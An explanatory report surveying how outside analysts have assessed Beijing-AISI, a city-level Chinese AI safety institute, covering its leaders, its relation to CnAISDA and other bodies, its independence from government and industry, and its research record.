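# Outside Assessments of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI)

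## What is Beijing-AISI, and who has assessed it from outside?

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is a city-level research institute that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and how to govern it. Several bureaus of the Beijing municipal government founded it on 3 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter issue from that autumn. Shanghai's city government had set up a similar laboratory about eight weeks earlier. Beijing-AISI is separate from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), an older institute that builds large AI models.

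Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), heads Beijing-AISI. He works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. According to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), he sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and signed the 2023 statement that ranks that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In China, he belongs to a national expert committee on AI governance. He still led Beijing-AISI in November 2025, when Yenching Academy's account of his lecture at Peking University, *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, introduced him as the institute's dean.

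Wei Kai was deputy director when Beijing-AISI was founded, and also ran the AI research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It is unclear whether Wei is still deputy director. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from 2026, names Wei as vice-chair of a new expert group and gives CAICT as the only affiliation, but that would be a natural way to list someone whose main job is at CAICT, even if they still held the Beijing post.

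Beijing-AISI, which answers to a city bureau, describes its field as "frontier research on AI safety risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance". It says it is working with partners on a system for evaluating the ethics and safety of AI, and on "Safe AI Foundational Models". According to a longer profile on the website of a laboratory at Beijing Normal University, one of its academic partners, the institute also wants to connect research with industry self-regulation and government oversight, study long-term risks, share Beijing's experience with other provinces, and "amplify China's voice" abroad. These broad ambitions, stated in promotional language, are evidence of what the founders wanted rather than of work done.

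Anyone searching for the institute needs more than one name. In October 2024 its Chinese name translated more directly as "laboratory" than as "institute". A November 2025 statement on the Beijing Normal University site calls Zeng the director of the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance", which appears to be the same body.

### What an AI safety institute does

The "AISI" in "Beijing-AISI" matches the usual abbreviation for "AI safety institute", a kind of body that the British and American governments introduced in November 2023 at the summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The fullest definition in the writing on China comes from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 paper by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The paper takes the British and American institutes as the model and defines AISIs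 as "government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI systems".

Such an institute does technical research, helps to set standards, and works with domestic companies and experts and with its counterparts abroad. Its research centres on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it tends to use them. The British institute, for instance, planned to test whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues note that the British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Outside analysts give no such figures for Beijing-AISI.

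The term "AISI" has broadened since 2023. Singer and colleagues apply it to government-backed organisations responsible for reducing AI risks, and they count ten jurisdictions that had launched one by February 2025. Some of these institutes focus mainly on privacy, bias or harmful content. Canada, France and India divided the work among existing bodies, and China did much the same with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its national counterpart to the foreign institutes. Whether Beijing-AISI counts as an AISI therefore depends a good deal on the definition. A public body with a mandate to reduce AI risks meets the broad definition almost automatically, but whether it meets a stricter one depends on whether it evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities, and how well.

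Three other Chinese organisations come up whenever analysts discuss this kind of work:

- Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research laboratory that exists mainly to support China's AI industry, but it also runs a widely used evaluation platform and has published safety benchmarks.
- BAAI, which the Beijing city government and the science ministry fund, develops models, evaluates them, and brings Chinese and foreign scientists together at its yearly conference.
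- CAICT has carried out third-party evaluations of AI products since 2018 and manages an industry alliance through which it probably has considerable influence over Chinese companies.

### Why "safety" is hard to translate

The Chinese word for "safety" in the institute's name, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that, depending on context, the word can refer to catastrophic risks from powerful AI, protecting models against hackers, or keeping politically sensitive material out of their output. He writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make the meaning clear. In his reading, Communist Party leaders who called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable seem for years to have been thinking of national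 security and sovereign control rather than the technical safety of the systems.

The word's double meaning has a history. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, points out in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) that CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. Xi Jinping also regularly stresses the balance between security and development, so the word carries political weight in any official title. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (July 2025) warned that Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

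This matters most when a Chinese institution reports that it has tested a model. IAPS gives the example of BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval. The platform's "safety and values" section checks whether a model produces content that harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. It also checks whether the model helps with cyberattacks or crimes or reveals private information, which a British or American evaluator would recognise as safety questions. National guidance on testing generative AI, issued in February 2024, was similarly mixed. It set out tests for bias, privacy violations and political content, and encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception without saying how to test for them. A later draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted the long-term risks.

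Context sometimes shows which meaning of *anquan* applies. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, though which threats remained unclear.

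Beijing-AISI's profile mentions long-term risks, which suggests that at least some of its mandate concerns safety in the international sense. The phrase "ethics and safety evaluation" is more ambiguous, since tests under that heading could cover bioweapons, insults to the party, or both, and it is impossible to tell which without seeing them.

### The analysts and their evidence

No outside analyst is known to have published a full-length study of Beijing-AISI. The known outside comments total about eight sentences, spread across four publications on other subjects.

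| Publication | Date | Main subject | Space given to Beijing-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Autumn 2024 | News of AI safety and governance in China | Two sentences on its founding and leaders, and one entry in a list of papers |
| IAPS | October 2024 | Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American institutes | Three sentences, and a shared bullet point in the summary |
| DigiChina | 6 February 2025 | CnAISDA, just before its launch event | One sentence |
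| Singer and colleagues | 16 June 2025 | CnAISDA | Two sentences, one of them in a profile of Zeng Yi |

Concordia AI is the closest to events and also the most entangled in them. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk about the organisation's research, Kwan Yee Ng calls it a "Beijing based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance". It steadily monitors policy documents, technical papers and expert statements. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published four months before Beijing-AISI existed, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI and identified 11 research groups behind much of that work. A new edition appeared in July 2026.

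Concordia also works in the field it describes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reports on the organisation's own platform for monitoring frontier-model risks, which makes Concordia an evaluator too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* mentions that Concordia has partnered with Shanghai AI Lab on frontier-risk work. In March 2024 Concordia joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short biography of Concordia's founder, lists a foreign affiliation, with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Tse and Zeng Yi were two of the three Chinese signatories of a September 2024 declaration on the scientific understanding of AI. An organisation with these ties might hesitate to rank its partners in public. This hardly matters for Beijing-AISI, because Concordia's newsletter item on it gives only a date and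 two names and contains no assessment.

In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest asked which Chinese bodies a foreign safety institute should talk to. They reviewed English-language sources, mainly Concordia's publications and Sheehan's essays, then searched in Chinese on Google, Sogou and Chinese government websites. To qualify as a counterpart, an organisation had to perform at least one core function of an AISI and have close links to the government. This approach favours bodies with a visible record, but Beijing-AISI was only weeks old, and much of the English-language material they reviewed was older than the institute. They cite the institute's own website for its current projects, so their passage on it is a careful reading of what Beijing-AISI said about itself, with a short interpretation added.

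DigiChina's article is a quick analysis of CnAISDA's launch, which was thinly documented. It relied on the new association's English-only website, a few references on Chinese social media and the programme of the Paris AI summit, and it acknowledges that much was still unknown. It mentions Beijing-AISI only in connection with the association's membership list.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest had much richer material, including dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They used it to explain CnAISDA, though, and it is unclear how much of it concerned the Beijing institute. They say that Beijing-AISI "appears to carry out" safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models, but the only source they cite for this is the institute's own page listing its leaders and scientists. The interviews that support the paper's account of CnAISDA therefore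 may not support this remark.

Sheehan's contribution is indirect. The August 2024 article appeared exactly a week before Beijing-AISI was founded, when Beijing had not announced a national institute but there were rumours of one. It suggests looking at any new body's mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a later paper by Sheehan and Singer (2025), is about a national framework for AI standards.

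Sheehan also commented on drafts of both the IAPS and the Carnegie papers. Singer, the lead author of the Carnegie paper, had given feedback on the IAPS paper, as had Gabriel Wagner, who now writes much of Concordia's newsletter. The two papers share two authors, some reviewers and some source material. They are therefore closer to one continuing line of research than to two independent assessments, and any agreement between them about Beijing-AISI should count for less. Both also describe a very young organisation, little more than nine months old when the later paper appeared.

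## Where do analysts place it among Chinese AI safety bodies, and how much influence do they see?

Outside analysts mostly consider Beijing-AISI peripheral among China's AI safety institutions and describe it as a city-level counterpart to the national institutes abroad. In 2026, one analyst described it as having a larger role. None cites a case in which the institute changed national policy. Concordia AI's review of 2024 and a report on a 2026 conference in Shanghai also comment on the institute, in addition to the four publications from 2024 and 2025.

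### The first placements

In their October 2024 paper, Elmgren and Guest recommended five Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. They sorted the five by purpose and did not rank them against each other:

- CAICT, for evaluations
- Shanghai AI Lab, for technical research and evaluations, and for international cooperation
- TC260, a cybersecurity committee within China's national standards body, for standards
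- BAAI, for international cooperation
- the Institute for AI International Governance, a policy research institute at Tsinghua University, also for international cooperation

Only CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI got credit for research, standards and cooperation alike.

Beijing-AISI appears near the end of the paper, under "Other AI safety institutions". IAPS described these as new bodies that may hope for official recognition as the national institute. It found "limited activity to see from them so far", but thought they could become promising partners once they were better established. Elmgren and Guest read the abbreviation on Beijing-AISI's English website as "suggesting an intention to serve as an AISI-like institution".

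Elmgren and Guest left Beijing-AISI off their shortlist only because it was new and there was nothing to assess, so its absence does not reflect a judgement of its quality. By contrast, they objected to Peng Cheng Lab, a state research laboratory, because of its close links to the military, and to the Cyberspace Administration of China because it runs online censorship.

A few months later, Concordia AI wrote in its review of 2024 that China had no national AISI but that "local governments in Beijing and Shanghai have created similar bodies". It added that there had been no news of the Shanghai body's activity since its launch, but did not say this about Beijing's, which is a small point in the institute's favour. Concordia AI also counted at least three government-backed institutions that had published safety benchmarks or evaluations for frontier AI, but didn't name them there, so it is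 unclear whether Beijing-AISI was one.

### The contest to become China's AISI

Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of what happened in 2024. They saw no sign that China might set up an institute until June, when several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea. Rumours of a national institute followed the party leadership's July call for oversight, and people in the field seemed to be debating what form it would take and who would lead it. Several groups "appeared to be making bids to become China's AISI". Singer and colleagues based this on the opening of new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and on new websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI.

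"Appeared" is an important hedge, because the paper describes no formal competition and doesn't say outright that Beijing-AISI put itself forward. It does say that the institute "functions like an AISI for the Beijing municipality", which has a status similar to a province's. That is the clearest placement any analyst had offered by mid-2025, but it is loose, since Singer and colleagues don't list which functions they mean and hedge on whether the institute carries out evaluations.

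Zeng Yi had been active in this contest before Beijing-AISI existed. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the AISIs. IAPS doubted that the network was much of a hub, because its homepage only linked to existing work by its listed members and had no Chinese version. In a speech at the United Nations that September, the month Beijing-AISI opened, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AISI.

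That second name is exactly how DigiChina translates the Chinese name of CnAISDA, the national counterpart that appeared five months later. DigiChina also found an anonymous website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive first captured in September 2024. In early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that nobody had announced a Chinese AISI. Either Zeng knew about plans for a national network well before the public did, or the network's founders adopted a name he was already using. Both possibilities make it hard to see him simply as a rival of CnAISDA.

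### CnAISDA and its missing member

CnAISDA made its debut at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) groups as follows:

- Universities and research institutes: CASIA, Peking University and Tsinghua University
- State-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
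- Government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and it also advises the government. When Singer and colleagues examined it, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its members remained responsible for any model testing. Singer and colleagues thought this design spared the government from having to "pick winners" among competing institutions. The association's exact relationship with the state is still unclear, although AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed its government backing.

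In its article just before the launch, DigiChina observed that the membership list "notably excludes" Beijing-AISI and the similar body in Shanghai. The word "notably" suggests surprise, but the article doesn't explain the exclusion. In July 2026, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still named the same eight founders. A list of founders might not include members who joined later, but no source reports that Beijing-AISI has joined.

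| Body | Sponsor | Level of government | Main functions | Founding member of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-AISI | Bureaus of the Beijing city government | Municipal, equal in rank to a province | Risk and governance research, evaluation, convening | No |
| BAAI | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Municipal and national | Model development, evaluation, convening | Yes |
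| Shanghai AI Lab | Chinese state | Not specified by IAPS | Model development, evaluation, safety research | Yes |
| CAICT | Industry ministry (MIIT) | National | Policy research, third-party evaluation, standards, running an industry alliance | Yes |

One possible explanation is that Beijing-AISI bid for the national role and lost. This fits the reports of rival bids and IAPS's guess about the institute's ambitions. But Singer and colleagues profile Zeng as one of four notable figures involved in building CnAISDA, and it would be odd for the leader of a defeated bid to be among them. The others are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The coalition also gave no single institute the title, so Beijing-AISI would have lost only in the sense that every bidder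 did.

The omission may instead reflect rank. Both missing bodies were city-level and less than eight months old. BAAI is a member even though it also depends partly on city money, but perhaps its second sponsor, the science ministry, made the difference. A strong record in AI safety can't have been required, because CCID was admitted despite having what Singer and colleagues call "little connection to AI specifically".

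The explanation that fits the most facts is that both city bodies already had access to CnAISDA through their parent institutions. Zeng works at CASIA and Wei Kai at CAICT, both of which are members. AI Frontiers names Zeng and Wei among the leaders featured on CnAISDA's website, Zeng as a representative of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Wei of CAICT. The Shanghai laboratory had a similar link, since a research centre at Shanghai AI Lab was one of its two founders.

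The staff overlap too. The World Internet Conference is a Chinese gathering that central government ministries support. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Beijing-AISI, CASIA and a Beijing key laboratory in one contributor entry, with the same five people under all three names. A separate seat for Beijing-AISI might have added a name to CnAISDA without adding many people. This is an inference from affiliations, and no source settles why the organisers chose CASIA over the institute with "AI Safety" in its title.

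### Zeng Yi's influence and the institute's

Much of the influence that analysts associate with Beijing-AISI belongs to its director. Zeng briefed the Security Council in July 2023 and took part in the Bletchley summit that November, well before the institute opened. He also served on the UN's advisory body and on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which aims to establish what scientists agree on about the risks of advanced AI. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a short biography from Responsible AI UK, adds expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. It also credits him with running or founding four other centres and networks, so those who invite Zeng are not necessarily inviting him as a representative of Beijing-AISI.

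Zeng's most direct channel to Chinese policymakers is the national expert committee on AI governance, which Singer and colleagues describe as a high-level body that helps to shape policy. The committee advises the science ministry, and in 2021, three years before Beijing-AISI existed, it published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues also suggest, citing a speech by Xi Jinping, that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the country's leaders. If they are right, some of that influence may be Zeng's, but they attribute it to a group of well-connected experts and describe no role for the Beijing institute.

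There is some evidence of the institute acting under its own name. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Beijing-AISI co-organised a programme that included a symposium on the safety risks of frontier AI, held in Beijing on 20 March 2026. The host appears to have been the AI expert committee that the conference created in 2024, which Zeng said at the time would work on safety and governance. Committee members and more than 50 experts from around the world discussed the outline of a report on understanding and governing frontier AI risks.

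This makes the institute a convener with access to a conference backed by ministries. But Zeng chaired the meeting, co-chairs the committee and co-leads the programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the invitation was due to the institute.

### A larger part in 2026

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society who attended the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, gives the most generous view of Beijing-AISI's place among Chinese AI safety bodies. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that China is building a network of specialised bodies that includes researchers associated with Beijing-AISI, and that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question.

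Triolo says Shanghai, chiefly through Shanghai AI Lab, builds the technical tools for testing advanced models, while Beijing works out which risks the tests should cover and why. He says Zeng's institute does the Beijing work together with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and that Zeng's group has pushed Chinese research towards autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. On this account, Beijing-AISI helps set the agenda for other evaluators, a much bigger role than a city's own AISI would have.

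His evidence comes mostly from presentations, closed meetings and conversations at the conference, where he was also a panellist. He doesn't name any regulator or company that has adopted the institute's list of risks.

The work is also less neatly divided than Triolo suggests. CnAISDA held a closed workshop at the same conference on 18 July. According to an account published by the Institute for AI International Governance, Yao presented the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, the kind of work Triolo assigns to Shanghai. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model" for safety capabilities, which Triolo credits to Tsinghua. The account does not list Zeng or Beijing-AISI among the speakers.

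Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same publication, found that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, and that companies treated safety as compliance. Loss of human control over AI was gaining attention in some safety institutions but was largely absent from the companies' priorities. If Graylin is right, a body that defines catastrophic risks may be shaping what researchers study without yet affecting what regulators check.

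No analyst credits Beijing-AISI with legal powers. Triolo notes little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to another developer's model before release. The cyberspace regulators have that power, including in Beijing. Concordia AI explains in its review of 2024 that developers of public chatbots and image generators must let those regulators test a model before release, and that both the provincial and the national authorities must approve it.

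### Local pilots and national tasks

A city institute could still matter nationally if Beijing served as a testing ground. Ng explained in 2024 that China has long tried out policies locally and then adopted the successful ones nationwide. Ng's organisation had identified six province-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Those policies mainly promoted the industry but also had provisions on ethics and safety testing. A senior official of the national legislature had suggested that he preferred local trials and flexible use of existing rules to an immediate national AI law.

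Beijing-AISI's planned evaluation system would suit a trial of this kind, and the institute says it wants to share the city's experience with other provinces. But Ng was speaking about policies and did not mention the institute. No analyst reports that a ministry has adopted anything Beijing-AISI tried first.

The publicly known national assignments have gone to other bodies. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the industry ministry began work in July 2026 on a safety benchmark for generative AI, which will cover 31 specific risks. The ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is in charge of the benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it. Beijing-AISI could have applied, but Chen's article doesn't mention the institute.

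China's industry ministry set up a technical committee on AI standards in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. Concordia AI reported that by March 2025 the committee had drafted a plan to finish several relevant standards within two to three years, but did not name Beijing-AISI in connection with the plan.

The broader national guidance comes from TC260, which works under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), the committee warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and might outpace human control. Zeng has long raised similar concerns. The preface doesn't name the specialist bodies, research institutes and companies that helped with the drafting, so Beijing-AISI may or may not have been among them.

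CAICT has an established national role. The industry alliance it manages had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups by 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), and issued 58 technical specifications in 2025. If Wei Kai is still deputy director of Beijing-AISI, he could in principle connect it to the alliance, but no analyst describes such a link.

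## How independent is it of government and industry?

None of the known outside assessments gives an explicit verdict on Beijing-AISI's independence. The available evidence is mostly about the institute's legal form, its partners and its leaders' other jobs, with very little about how it behaves when its sponsors' interests are at stake. Beijing-AISI has ties to the government that sponsors it, the companies whose models it tests, and the other institutes that analysts compare it with, and it might depend on any of them.

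### Government

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to a profile on the website of Beijing Normal University's Liu Chao Lab. Judging by its name, the bureau is responsible for developing the city's technology industry, so it has an interest in seeing the sector whose risks Beijing-AISI studies grow.

The city government's plans had a similar emphasis. In July 2024, less than six weeks before the institute opened, the city published an action plan for using AI in fields such as robotics, education and health care. Concordia AI found one paragraph in it on safety and security, which called for standards for safety testing, tests of ethical alignment and a system to warn of risks. Beijing-AISI's stated projects closely resemble these measures. The city may have set the institute's agenda, or Zeng and the city may have wanted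 the same things.

The profile calls Beijing-AISI a "new-type research and development institution", an official category in China. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) set out how such bodies should work. They are legally separate from the government, draw money from several sources, and have more freedom over hiring and pay than traditional state institutes.

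| Question | Answer in the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the research topics? | The institution |
| Who chooses its head? | Normally a board that includes funders, industry experts and the institution's own representatives |
| Where does the money come from? | Funders, research grants, government purchases of services, and the sale of technology and consulting |
| Who can close it? | Whoever established it |
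| What is the Communist Party's role? | A Party organisation inside the institution provides political guidance and makes sure it follows the Party's leadership |

Under the guidelines, an institution chooses its own topics, but its board reviews the budget and yearly work plan, and its founders can shut it down. Beijing-AISI's founders are bureaus of the city government. It is unclear how closely the institute follows the guidelines, and the provisions on having a board and on who sits on it apply only "in principle".

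It is also unclear how Beijing-AISI is registered. The guidelines allow a new-type institution to be a private non-profit, a company or a "public institution", the usual form for Chinese universities and hospitals. The choice affects its independence, because government departments create and lead public institutions and usually pay at least part of their costs. A private non-profit would be more independent of the state, and a company would have more reason to seek commercial income.

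Research on similar institutions in Guangdong, the southern province that pioneered them, suggests how independent such institutions are in practice. Conlé (2024), in *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, found that they all operate with "some degree of separation from government". But local governments also finance laboratories and service centres within the institutes, which lets them influence research priorities. Even the institutes registered as public institutions have no guaranteed state funding, so they have to keep finding sources of income.

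Beijing may offer its new-type R&D institutions more security. The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) reports that the city has ten of them and gives their researchers long-term support and more control over research directions and funds. The article names only a biology institute, so it is unclear whether Beijing-AISI is one of the ten.

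The state normally supervises Chinese research bodies of this kind. DigiChina noted that all eight members of CnAISDA are under state supervision, although the association's own relationship with the government is unclear. IAPS cites research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found extensive Party control over the administration, staffing and research priorities of Chinese universities.

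Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics gain influence from this closeness, since they are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach officials, and many advise senior Party leaders. In return, their institutions stay in line with national goals, partly because university presidents are generally Party officials. Singer and colleagues were writing about universities, above all Tsinghua, but Zeng's position is similar. He works for a state academy and belongs to two national committees, one on AI governance and, according to Responsible AI UK, one on AI ethics.

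Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction while holding posts like these, so people in such posts can evidently express alarming views about AI in general. It is less clear whether Beijing-AISI could publish a damaging finding about a particular Chinese model that the government was promoting, and none of the outside assessments describes a case that would test this.

State sponsorship alone doesn't distinguish Beijing-AISI from its foreign counterparts. The British and American institutes began as government organisations, and if Beijing-AISI is a separate legal entity, it is formally further from government than they were. IAPS wanted potential partners to have close links to government because such bodies are more likely to influence policy and are more natural counterparts for a foreign AISI. It considered the lack of such links a weakness of Zeng's earlier Chinese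 AI Safety Network. Government ties may therefore appeal to those who want an effective partner in Beijing, though they would worry anyone looking for an independent check on Chinese AI.

The sponsor's definition of harm may matter more than the sponsorship itself. IAPS points out that institutions linked to the Chinese party-state may differ from AISIs in democratic countries over what counts as misinformation or a threat to public order. Even an honest, technically competent evaluator could give a model a good safety score partly because it avoids criticizing the Party.

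### Industry

Beijing-AISI has "strategic partnerships" with at least six companies. Two versions of its profile give different English names for some of them, and neither explains what the companies sell or what the partnerships involve. The names below come from Liu Chao Lab's second version.

- **RealAI** is an AI security startup, according to Concordia AI. Its co-founder Zhu Jun is a Tsinghua professor who also supervised a 2024 benchmark for the trustworthiness of AI models that handle both text and images.
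- **Ascend Innovation** shares its name with Huawei's Ascend line of AI hardware and software, which suggests a connection.
- **Jingxi Zhigu** has the same name as a computing centre in western Beijing that Huawei and local government bodies set up.
- **Zhongke Wenge, Trusfort and Smartcloud Testing** appear in the profile without any description.

If Jingxi Zhigu is the computing centre, it has customers among AI developers. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* reports that the centre supplies computing power to a registration office that opened in July 2024. That office helps companies file official documents for large language models, and iFlytek and Baichuan were among the first AI companies to register algorithms there. Both Huawei-linked names would also connect Beijing-AISI to Huawei, which builds AI models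 as well as chips.

These partnerships could create conflicts of interest. A security company such as RealAI could benefit if a public institute's tests favoured the kind of protection it sells. A computing provider might not want its customers' models to fail. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, three of China's best-known model developers, are not among the six partners named in the profile, but those six are given only as examples, so there may be others.

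Working with industry is normal for a safety institute. IAPS notes that the American institute signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and an evaluator often needs a developer's help to examine an unreleased model. Judging whether Beijing-AISI's partnerships compromise it requires knowing whether the companies pay the institute, whether it tests their products, and who decides what it publishes.

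The 2019 guidelines allow new-type institutions to earn money from technical services and consulting, and they encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for buying these services. Researchers can receive shares or a portion of the profits when their work becomes a product. An institute in this category could therefore earn money from a company whose model it was testing, although there is no evidence that Beijing-AISI has done so.

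The guidelines contain no rule on testing the products of a funder or partner. They call for systems to protect research integrity and an advisory committee that covers ethics, and they encourage but don't require public annual reports. Beijing-AISI's profile doesn't mention a conflict-of-interest policy, and it is unclear whether the institute has one.

Conlé explains that China designed institutions in this category to help move knowledge from research into industry, so closeness to companies is one of their strengths. The same closeness is a risk for a body that is supposed to find faults in companies' products. Beijing-AISI's stated aim of connecting researchers, companies and government doesn't resolve this problem, because it describes the role of a go-between rather than an independent inspector.

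The institute's plan to build "Safe AI Foundational Models" could add another conflict of interest. If it releases a model, it will be assessing competitors' products as well as its own. BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab already both build and evaluate models, so this would make Beijing-AISI more like other Chinese evaluators.

CAICT faces a different commercial pressure. IAPS thinks companies take part in CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps them attract customers. Since companies can opt out, CAICT has a reason to avoid being too harsh. Beijing-AISI has no known power to demand access to models, so it might face the same problem with unreleased systems. Its lack of legal power matters much less for openly released models such as DeepSeek-R1, which it can test without permission.

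Zeng also has some contact with a large developer through his other work. The World Internet Conference lists two Alibaba Cloud employees among the members of its AI safety programme and the contributors to its report, alongside Zeng, staff from BAAI and CAICT, and an academic from the University of Cambridge. The list includes people who only commented on the text, so it doesn't show that Alibaba influenced the conclusions.

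### Other institutes

Beijing-AISI's closest ties are to the Chinese institutes that analysts compare it with. Its founding leaders also held posts elsewhere, Zeng at CASIA and Wei Kai at CAICT. According to its profile, the institute has invited researchers from three universities (Tsinghua, Peking and Beijing Normal), as well as from CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All of these except Beijing Normal belong to CnAISDA, though the Academy does so through CASIA.

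Zeng's other posts add to the overlap. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. CASIA leads that laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Liu Chao, whose own laboratory hosts the profile of Beijing-AISI, is the key laboratory's deputy director, so the most detailed description of the institute's supervisor and partners comes from a close colleague of its director.

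Arrangements like this are common for new-type institutions. In Guangdong, local governments usually set them up with a university, research institute or company, and Conlé considers university offshoots the most important group. Under the 2019 guidelines, some researchers are also expected to work part-time while keeping their university or institute jobs, under a contract between the two sides. The terms for Zeng and Wei are unknown, including how much time they had to work for Beijing-AISI and what would happen if their two employers disagreed.

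The overlap gives a new institute experienced researchers it would otherwise have to recruit, and Wei's appointment linked it to the industry ministry through CAICT. But CAICT is also an evaluator with its own interests, and someone working for both bodies might prefer to divide the work between them rather than have Beijing-AISI challenge CAICT's results.

Zeng's multiple roles also make the institute's research hard to attribute. Concordia AI lists an October 2024 paper under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing-AISI and the Center for Long-term AI. Zeng works for the first, heads the second and founded the third. The paper could therefore be the work of a single team, although three affiliations would normally suggest a collaboration between separate organisations.

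For the same reason, if Beijing-AISI and CASIA both judged a model safe, the second judgement would add little evidence unless different people had done the testing. A result from Shanghai AI Lab would be a better check because there is no sign that it shares leaders with Beijing-AISI, although the lab also depends on state support.

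## What has it produced, and how do analysts rate that record?

No outside analyst is known to have rated the quality of Beijing-AISI's work. Analysts have briefly mentioned its evaluations, one software tool and a report that Zeng Yi co-led. They have said nothing about two large studies in which the institute tested named AI models, including Chinese ones.

### What analysts have credited

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the institute "appears to carry out" safety-relevant evaluations. This remark leaves open whether the evaluations existed, which models they covered and how good they were. "Safety-relevant" could also mean anything from checking for rude language to testing whether a model will help with chemical weapons.

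The hedge was more cautious than necessary. A month earlier, the institute's researchers had published results for dozens of models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and put their code online.

The same Carnegie paper warns that the "quality and nature of these evaluations is sometimes unclear", but that sentence is about CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, not Beijing-AISI.

In 2026 Concordia AI credited the institute with a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in China and prompted warnings from several government agencies. Concordia AI mentions the tool in one clause of a list of technical responses, alongside work by Tsinghua and Ant Group and by a team that included CAICT.

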